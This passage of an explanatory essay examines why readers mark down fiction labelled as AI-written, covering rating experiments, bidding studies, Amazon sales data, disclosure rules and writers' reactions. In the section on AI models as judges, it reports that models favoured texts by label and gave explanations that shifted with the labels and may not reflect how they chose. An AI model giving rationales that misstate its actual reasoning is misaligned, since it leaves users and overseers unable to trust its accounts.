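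Readers who guessed that the stories took longer to write also enjoyed them more, even among those who knew the author was an AI (a correlation of 0.37). This seems to be good support for the effort explanation, but readers may have guessed longer times because they enjoyed the stories.

The mediation results for one of the stories, *The Endless Summer*, suggest that this happened. According to *Know Your Author*, the lower time estimates should have lowered enjoyment of the AI-labelled version by about one point out of seven. But it scored 4.88, slightly above the 4.79 for the human-labelled version. Either the AI label raised enjoyment by 1.1 points in some unknown way, or believing that a story took longer to write doesn't raise enjoyment by as much as the correlation implies.

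The Michigan experiments on collaboration also fit this explanation poorly. A person who writes with an AI presumably does more work than an AI alone, so readers should mark a collaboration down less, but they marked it down just as much. Readers might believe that people who use AI do almost nothing themselves, and some say so. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a participant who learned that a text was 70 percent AI-written complained that there was "barely any effort to proofread". A better test would tell readers that the same AI story had taken either ten seconds or ten weeks of revision.

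### Lived experience

John le Carré's past work for British intelligence helped his publishers advertise his spy novels. Readers expect an author who has been close to such events to describe them convincingly. They tend to credit AI with some ability to plan and act, but not to feel. *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) argues that this lowers their expectations of AI fiction.

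If so, the AI label should hurt stories about everyday human life the most. In the first of Messingschlager and Appel's experiments, 325 Germans read a short contemporary story about a couple who were either saying a final goodbye or running late for a flight. Absorption averaged 4.91 out of 7 for readers who thought a person had written the story and 4.35 for those who thought an AI had (*d* = 0.45).

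The second experiment gave 489 Americans either a contemporary story or one about robots in a distant future. The label had the same effect on the contemporary stories as before, but a smaller one on the science fiction (*d* = 0.17). According to Messingschlager and Appel's abstract, absorption in the science fiction did not differ between the labels. But if the label made no difference, a drop of that size would occur by chance in about six experiments out of 100, so a small penalty is more likely than none.

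Appel and colleagues later described the smaller effect as expected. The original paper did suggest that readers might see AI as a competent author of stories about technology, which would reduce the effect. But its formal hypothesis did not specify whether the effect would be smaller or larger, because robots in the story might also have kept reminding readers of the AI author.

There were only two stories of each kind, and a similar effect didn't hold up when the Michigan team tested it again. In one of their experiments, with 2,739 readers, the penalty on creativity and enjoyment was smaller when the characters were aliens. When they repeated it with 3,510 readers and revised stories, that difference disappeared, and the penalty on creativity may even have been larger for the alien stories. The robot stories in the repeat had a slightly smaller penalty on enjoyment, though this could easily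 be chance. So the genre effect may be real but specific to stories about technology.

Messingschlager and Appel's labels also included details beyond the author's name. Readers in the AI group learned that creative AIs use algorithms to generate new stories from the structures of existing works, while the human author's label added only a birth year and a college. Some readers may have reacted to the unflattering description of AI, which could help explain why the drop was larger than in the Michigan experiments.

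### Low expectations

Readers may mark AI stories down because they expect them to be poor. This can happen without any hostility. Suppose Ruth isn't entirely sure of her own judgement, so her rating mixes her impression of the story with what she expects from its author:

rating = w × impression + (1 − w) × expectation

If Ruth's impression is 7 out of 10, w is 0.8, and she expects a 6 from human authors and a 4.5 from AI, she will give the story 6.8 under the human label and 6.5 under the AI label. Her fairly mild doubt about AI lowers the rating by about 4 percent, which is between the Villanova and Michigan figures.

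People who think well of AI should then show little or no penalty. In *Know Your Author*, readers with a high opinion of AI were about as willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written as one labelled as human-written, while those with a low opinion were less willing to recommend the one with the AI label. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the groups, but the study had only 253 readers. Messingschlager and Appel, with almost twice as many, found no sign that attitudes to AI changed the label's effect on how absorbed readers were. The Michigan team also found no consistent difference by familiarity with AI tools.

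Beliefs about creativity may matter more than a general liking for AI. In one painting experiment, described in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the penalty came entirely from people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human. A meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), found that the penalty also varied with age. A bias that varies with people's beliefs and age is more likely to be learned, so there is reason to doubt Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'*, which calls it innate.

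Expectations also can't explain why some readers change their minds about a story after finishing it. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), people read stories about a civic issue and only afterwards learned that AI had been involved. Many said this made no difference to them, but others felt the stories had become less genuine, and one wrote, "I no longer value what I read".

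### Moral objection

A reader who thinks AI shouldn't write fiction at all has a reason to mark down a story labeled as AI-written, however good it is. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) describes AI use as a "purity test" in creative circles, where people treat a writer who consults a chatbot much like one who uses it to generate a whole work.

This explanation predicts what the Michigan team found. Readers marked stories down as much for AI assistance as for AI authorship, and praise for AI's abilities did little to reduce the penalty. The explanations based on effort and lived experience both predict a smaller penalty when a person is involved. But this evidence is only indirect, because the researchers don't seem to have asked readers whether they thought AI writing was wrong. The closest measure was identity threat, roughly the feeling that AI endangers part of who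 one is, and it did not explain the penalty in either of the two experiments that included it.

The Michigan data also end in June 2024, two years before the Axios article. The penalty could now be larger than 6.2 percent if moral objections have grown stronger since then, or smaller if people have got used to AI writing.

### AI models as judges

AI models share people's bias against writing labeled as AI-written, and show it more strongly. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested both in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles.

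The researchers took 30 of Queneau's retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a version in Cockney. GPT-4 then rewrote Queneau's plainest version in each of the same styles. The judges saw both texts and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels.

| Judges | AI text chosen, no labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
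|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the gap between the last two columns. It is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models.

The top row fits the headline about a disappearing preference better than any Villanova result does. People slightly favoured the AI texts without labels and had no clear favourite with true labels. But the effects of the texts and the labels probably cancelled out. The two labelled columns average 54.7 percent, almost the same as the 55.3 percent without labels. This fits a steady lead of about 5 points for the AI texts, with labels moving choices by about 7 points in either direction.

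One label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some people may have deferred to a famous author rather than to humans in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and found much the same bias, but they ran this version only on AI models. The figure for human readers may therefore be somewhat too high.

Inattention explains little of the difference between people and models. In *Know Your Author*, 14 percent of participants couldn't recall the label. If the same share of Haverals and Martin's readers had ignored theirs, the bias among the rest would be about 16 points, still less than half the models' bias. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up the association from writing that criticises AI, and that preference training then strengthened it. To check this, researchers would have to test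 the same models before and after that training.

The models also had to explain their choices, and the explanations changed with the labels. For the Cockney pair, they chose GPT-4's text 23 percent of the time when it was labeled correctly and 90 percent of the time when it was labeled as human. With the correct labels, one model praised Wright's phonetic spelling as a deep commitment to the accent. When the labels were swapped, another called her version "nearly incomprehensible". Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice, and the human judges didn't explain their choices, so there is no evidence that people switch standards in this way.

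If a model marks AI writing down, a learned association between "AI" and "worse" must be enough to produce the bias, because a model has no career to protect and can't feel cheated by a story. That association could also be enough to bias some readers.

### Whether the penalty is a prejudice

Haverals and Martin use the phrase "very human prejudice" for the attitude that the models have absorbed. The case for calling it a prejudice is that the text is identical under both labels, so a reader who rates it lower under one is responding to something other than the writing.

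The experiments establish that much, but calling readers prejudiced also assumes that nothing outside the text should affect what a story is worth. Some critics accept this assumption. Roland Barthes argued in "The Death of the Author" that a writer's identity shouldn't govern how people read. Others think a story is partly an act of communication, so changing the author changes what the reader is judging. Repeating the experiments with more readers wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect ratings to fall when readers are told that an AI wrote the story.

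The charge is most convincing when readers rate something that is plainly in the text, such as coherence. A plot's coherence doesn't depend on who wrote it, so marking it down because of a label is a mistake on either view. The Michigan team asked some people to judge only objective quality and coherence, and found no sign that this made the penalty smaller.

People can avoid that mistake when the standard is clear. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Only 18 percent of people chose GPT-4's version when it was labeled as Queneau's, compared with 39 percent when it was labeled correctly. There were only about 30 people in each group, but the human label clearly didn't help the faulty text. The AI models did the opposite, choosing it 64 percent of the time under the human label and 29 percent under the true one.

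A reader could reply that the label is useful evidence, as in Ruth's sum. This is reasonable if the reader is right to expect AI stories to be worse. At Villanova, readers gave ChatGPT's stories higher ratings on average, so that expectation would have been wrong. It would have been right for the creative-writing students in Chakrabarty's experiment, who strongly preferred human passages to those from prompted AI.

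The opposing view, that the speaker matters, is strongest on questions of meaning. Haverals and Martin cite a 1991 experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, the art meta-analysis, found a similar pattern, with the AI label having only small effects on perception and emotion but a moderate one on knowledge and meaning. If Ruth wonders what the author meant by having the librarian drop the returned book on a trolley, it matters whether anyone meant anything, and she wouldn't obviously be wrong to lose interest in the question after learning that ChatGPT wrote the scene.

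Lived experience is a weaker defence of the penalty. Novelists write about murders they didn't commit and centuries they never saw, and readers rarely hold it against them. If experience is what counts, the penalty should be larger for a first-person story about grief than for one about aliens. It should also shrink when a person wrote the story with some help from AI. The Michigan experiments did not reliably find either difference. Lack of experience could justify marking some AI stories down, but it doesn't justify the nearly uniform penalty that readers apply.

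Fiction can also be valuable for its effect on the reader. The scholar interviewed in Edinburgh University Press' *Q&A with the author of Artificial Fiction* (2026) argues that human and artificial fiction can both move people and help them imagine other lives. If a story makes Ruth more patient with forgetful borrowers, she benefits whether a person or an AI wrote it. This doesn't answer the objection of a reader who wanted to hear from another person, but it is a reason not to treat an AI story as worthless.

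A reader doesn't have to show that AI stories are worse to want to know which stories are AI-written. The legal scholar Jacob Noti-Victor makes this case in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, arguing that AI works that "masquerade as human-made" deny people an informed choice, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026). Shoppers who buy free-range eggs don't have to claim that they can taste the difference. Similarly, a reader could consistently call a ChatGPT story well written and still refuse to read another. If a study asks only for a quality rating, that reader can record the objection only through the score.

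## Do these ratings predict what people buy, and what follows for labelling?

Ratings only loosely predict what people buy. When researchers asked people to bid for the end of a story, those who thought ChatGPT had written it gave it lower ratings but bid almost as much. On Amazon, self-published novels with a lot of AI text sell about half as many copies each as novels with none, even though readers in the Villanova experiment rated ChatGPT's stories higher.

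Neither result shows how many buyers a label on the cover would put off. The bidders had already read most of the story, and none of the Amazon books disclosed AI use. Authors who use AI have to guess how much disclosing it would hurt their sales, and as of December 2026 few rules require them to tell readers.

### Bidding for the end of a story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, recruited 654 Americans through Prolific. Participants read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and were told that they would next read an unpublished story representative of his work. GPT-4 had written the story, which was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. The researchers told half the participants that GPT-4 wrote it and left the other half to assume that Brown did. Brown had agreed to this use of his name, according to the registered *Pre-analysis Plan*.

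The story broke off about two-thirds of the way through. To read the rest, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and, separately, up to six minutes of work copying out text. The researchers then chose either money or work at random and drew a random amount of it. Anyone who had offered at least that much read the ending in exchange for the amount drawn, not the amount they had offered.

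Under this rule, readers do best to bid what the ending is worth to them. Suppose Ruth's library story stopped as the man reached the counter, and the ending was worth 20 cents to her. If she bid 30, she might have to pay 25. If she bid 10, she would miss the ending if the price was 15, even though she would gladly have paid that. Bidding 20 avoids both mistakes.

| | Assumed Brown wrote it | Told ChatGPT wrote it |
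|---|---|---|
| Average bid in money | 18.0 cents | 17.8 cents |
| Average bid in work | 2.34 minutes | 2.30 minutes |
| "The narrator sounds authentic" (0–10) | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Deserves a top literary journal (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The ratings differ by far more than chance would explain, but the differences in bids are negligible. This is odd, because people who rated the story higher did bid more for it, by 4.8 cents for each standard deviation increase in the overall rating.

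But that relationship also implies only a small difference in bids. The AI label lowered the overall rating by 0.28 standard deviations, which should lower the average bid by about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8). The standard error of the label's estimated effect on bids is also 1.3 cents, so the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish a drop of that size from no drop. The true effect on bids could plausibly be anything from a 15 percent fall to a 13 percent rise. A reliable test would have needed about 4,700 people.

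The same problem affects the paper's most striking result. Afterwards, 37 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing, yet even in this group the label made no clear difference to bids. But the group had only about 240 people, and their ratings would predict a drop in bids of about 2.4 cents, which is hard to detect with a standard error of roughly 2.1 cents. Their bids are therefore weak evidence that they don't act on what they said.

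Some features of the design may also have made the two groups' bids more similar. Participants set their offers with a slider that started in the middle, which could have drawn both groups towards the same number. People who have read most of a story want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it. A story about a writer tempted by AI may also be somewhat more interesting when AI is the author. Participants who saw the AI label were more likely to predict that the professor would use AI himself.

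Shoppers decide whether to buy a story before they read the first page, usually with several dollars at stake. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their result may not extend to the decision to start a story. The label made almost no difference to how long readers spent on the first part, but these readers were being paid, so their reading time is a poor guide to whether they would have chosen the story in a shop.

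### What sells on Amazon

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels to daily Amazon sales from a major publisher's private data. The novels were released as ebooks between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, the commercial AI detector, which divides a text into short windows and classifies each one. A book's score is the share of windows that Pangram did not classify as human-written.

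| Share of text flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These figures cover pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. They imply that the average book in the bottom row sold 53 percent as many copies as the average book in the top row.

An AI label can't explain the gap, because none of the books had one. Some buyers may have guessed that AI was involved, and reviewers can warn others. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines how such suspicions appear in marketplace reviews, but the reviews it studies are of technical and trade non-fiction.

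Detection errors probably don't explain it either. Pangram's published false-alarm rate is 0.04 percent. If that applied independently to each window and a novel had 300 windows, about 11 percent of entirely human novels would have at least one window flagged by mistake. The middle row could contain many human books, but a human novel would need more than 75 false alarms to reach the bottom row. Disguised AI text is a more serious problem. If careful authors rewrite AI prose until Pangram no longer flags it, their books count as human, leaving the bottom row with books by careless authors.

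AI books may also sell less partly because they appeared later, in a more crowded market, or in less popular genres, but these differences can't fully explain the gap. When Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked books only against others from the same genre and quarter, those with more than 25 percent AI text still made up 20 percent of all books but only 10 percent of the top-selling 5 percent.

That leaves many differences between the authors. Someone who has built a following over ten years may have less use for AI than a newcomer. An author who releases a book every week can't spend much on each cover or advertising campaign. The AI-heavy books also brought in about 8 percent less per copy, which suggests lower prices. Weak writing may well contribute too. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite work by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that books with AI-flagged previews get lower customer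 ratings and weaker sales.

All of this is consistent with the Villanova ratings. Sears and Weisberg chose six short stories and paid people to read them, so ChatGPT's three didn't have to attract readers. The 2,880 books in the bottom row are whole novels, made by many different people with varying amounts of care. Most people who passed them over never read a page, so the sales figures reflect marketing as much as prose.

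Some AI-heavy books sold far more than the average. One sold 80,431 copies in a year and took in $643,000. By the second quarter of 2026, AI-heavy books accounted for about 20 percent of the sales in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023.

### When it pays to conceal AI

An author who discloses AI use accepts whatever penalty the label brings. One who conceals it loses nothing unless somebody finds out. Suppose a novel would earn R if nobody mentioned AI. Disclosure reduces that by a share p. Exposure would cost the author C, and happens with probability q. Concealment then pays when:

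q × C < p × R

The next table compares two authors. It assumes that a label reduces sales by 6 percent, roughly the average drop in ratings in the Michigan experiments, and that one concealed book in 20 is exposed. The dollar amounts are invented.

| | New pen name | Established novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings without a label (R) | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of disclosing (6% of R) | $120 | $3,000 |
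| Loss if exposed (C) | $1,500 | $150,000 |
| Average cost of concealing (5% of C) | $75 | $7,500 |

Although both face the same penalty and risk, the established novelist does better by disclosing, because they have a reputation and future contracts to lose, while the author with the new pen name does better by keeping quiet. Chakrabarty and colleagues recount that the publisher Hachette dropped a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, in 2026 because outside analysts had concluded that AI wrote most of it. By contrast, an author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names, so exposure of one name would leave 20 others.

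The result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured in a shop. If buyers behave like Abel and Johnson's bidders, p may be close to zero, and authors have little reason to hide their use of AI. If a third of buyers refuse any book with an AI label, disclosure costs the first author $667, and concealment pays unless the chance of exposure is above 44 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that non-disclosure may give AI books an advantage, but they had no labelled books to compare.

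Authors who use AI only a little have another reason not to disclose it. The Michigan readers penalised partial AI use as heavily as full AI authorship, so a novelist who admits to drafting one chapter with ChatGPT may be judged as harshly as one who generated the whole book.

### What authors have to disclose

The European Union's main labelling rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act and took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide AI systems must mark the output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. People and organisations that use AI professionally must visibly label some of what they publish, but for text this duty covers only writing meant to inform the public on matters of public interest.

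In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) lists "AI-generated fantasy novels" among its examples of text that needs no label. A ChatGPT story sold in the EU may therefore contain a mark that software can detect but no label that readers can see.

The Act lets publishers leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. This is one of two exceptions that are easy to misapply to fiction. The review has to deal with substance, so a spell-check isn't enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI substantially rewrites the text after the editor signs off. A newspaper that publishes AI summaries of council decisions could need this exception, but a novelist doesn't, because the labelling duty doesn't apply to novels.

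The other concerns creative works, but only those containing deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic but false images, audio or video. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor must carry a disclosure, presented in a way that doesn't spoil the film. An audiobook read in an imitation of a real actor's voice would probably come under this rule, even though its text would not. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

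Amazon's rule does cover fiction. Since 2023, anyone publishing through Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, has had to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images or translations, according to Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform*. Text written by AI counts as AI-generated even if a person heavily edits it. As of February 2026, people who wrote the text themselves and used AI only to refine it did not have to disclose that.

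That rule requires authors to tell Amazon about AI text, but not readers. An author can therefore follow it, leave the disclosure off the book's page, and avoid the label penalty. This would explain how thousands of books with AI text could be on sale with no disclosure to buyers, although some of their authors may not have told Amazon either.

Certification marks human-written books instead of AI-written ones. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a scheme called Human Authored in January 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the book, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and can then display the Guild's logo. Nobody has to disclose AI use, but the scheme relies on the author's word, so if the logo raised sales, dishonest authors would have a reason to claim it.

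There is little evidence that certifying a book as human-written would raise its ratings. Sears and Weisberg compared a human label with an AI label, whereas a certified book competes mostly with books that have no label. *Know Your Author* included unlabelled stories, but it was too small to settle the question.

Authors who obeyed a compulsory cover label could no longer profit by concealing their use of AI. The rule would also need a dividing line, like Amazon's, between books that need the label and books that don't. If readers penalise any AI involvement about equally, an author just over that line would face the full penalty, while one just under it would face none. A lot of money would therefore depend on where the line was drawn, and no detector can establish whether a sentence written by a person began as a suggestion from ChatGPT.

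### How writers have responded

The poet and novelist Luke Kennard, who teaches creative writing at the University of Birmingham, objects to the technology itself. According to Il Foglio's account of his comments in the Guardian, he sees AI as predictive code built on a vast store of stolen writing and housed in data centres that harm the communities around them. He rejects the comparison with a spell-checker or thesaurus and calls AI an existential threat. Weisberg disagrees, arguing that AI can already write stories at least as good as people's and that we need to rethink what it can do.

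These positions conflict less than they seem to. Kennard could accept every rating in the Villanova experiment and still object, since a story can be enjoyable and still depend on work taken without permission. Il Foglio concludes that the wish for a human author is an aesthetic prejudice. But among Abel and Johnson's participants who claimed to value human writing more, 64 percent cited writers' livelihoods and 33 percent cited ethical or environmental concerns about AI, which are reasons unrelated to how good a story is.

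Other writers accept the results but dislike them. According to PC Gamer, Mark Lawrence responded to his own test by saying "I hate that AI can do this." The equal bids troubled Reed Johnson, who writes and studies fiction. In The Bowdoin Orient's *Creative machine* (2026), he worries that the market decides what gets written and who gets paid, so readers' dislike of AI will protect nobody if they pay for AI fiction anyway.

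Holloway, who reports for the Alliance of Independent Authors, similarly concludes from the Villanova study that writing may keep its value as a form of expression while becoming harder to earn a living from.

The Amazon data give that fear some support. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that, among books with no AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35 percent in fantasy and horror, the genre where AI text arrived latest and was least common. This fits their argument that a flood of cheap books takes sales from everyone else, but eight genres are too few to establish it, and fantasy may have sold better for unrelated reasons.

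In early December a dispute broke out over how to disclose AI fiction. *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, had included "The Last Hours", an AI-written story about the end of Alan Turing's life, in an autumn issue on how fiction imagines AI. The journal credited the story to Bridget Voss, who doesn't exist. Her biography described her as a former software engineer in Tucson whose stories had appeared in *Clarkesworld*, *Strange Horizons* and *The Dark*. *Clarkesworld* objected that the false biography had involved three real magazines, though it said publishing AI fiction was the journal's own problem.

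The editors disclosed in an essay after the story that they had invented Voss, and a published record describes how they took the text through three AI systems. They asked the systems to work in material from David Leavitt's essay on the history of AI paranoia, with a focus on Turing, and later to remove clichés and restore lost passages. In *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making*, Camestros Felapton (2026) concedes that anyone who reads the whole issue will learn the truth, but objects that the story and the author's page can circulate without the essay, and that the page presents Voss as real.

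For a reader who arrives by a direct link, the biography acts as a false human label. It is more persuasive than Villanova's because it includes a degree and a list of publications. Abel and Johnson also put a human name, Jason Brown, on a GPT-4 story, but Brown had given permission and every participant learned the truth before leaving.
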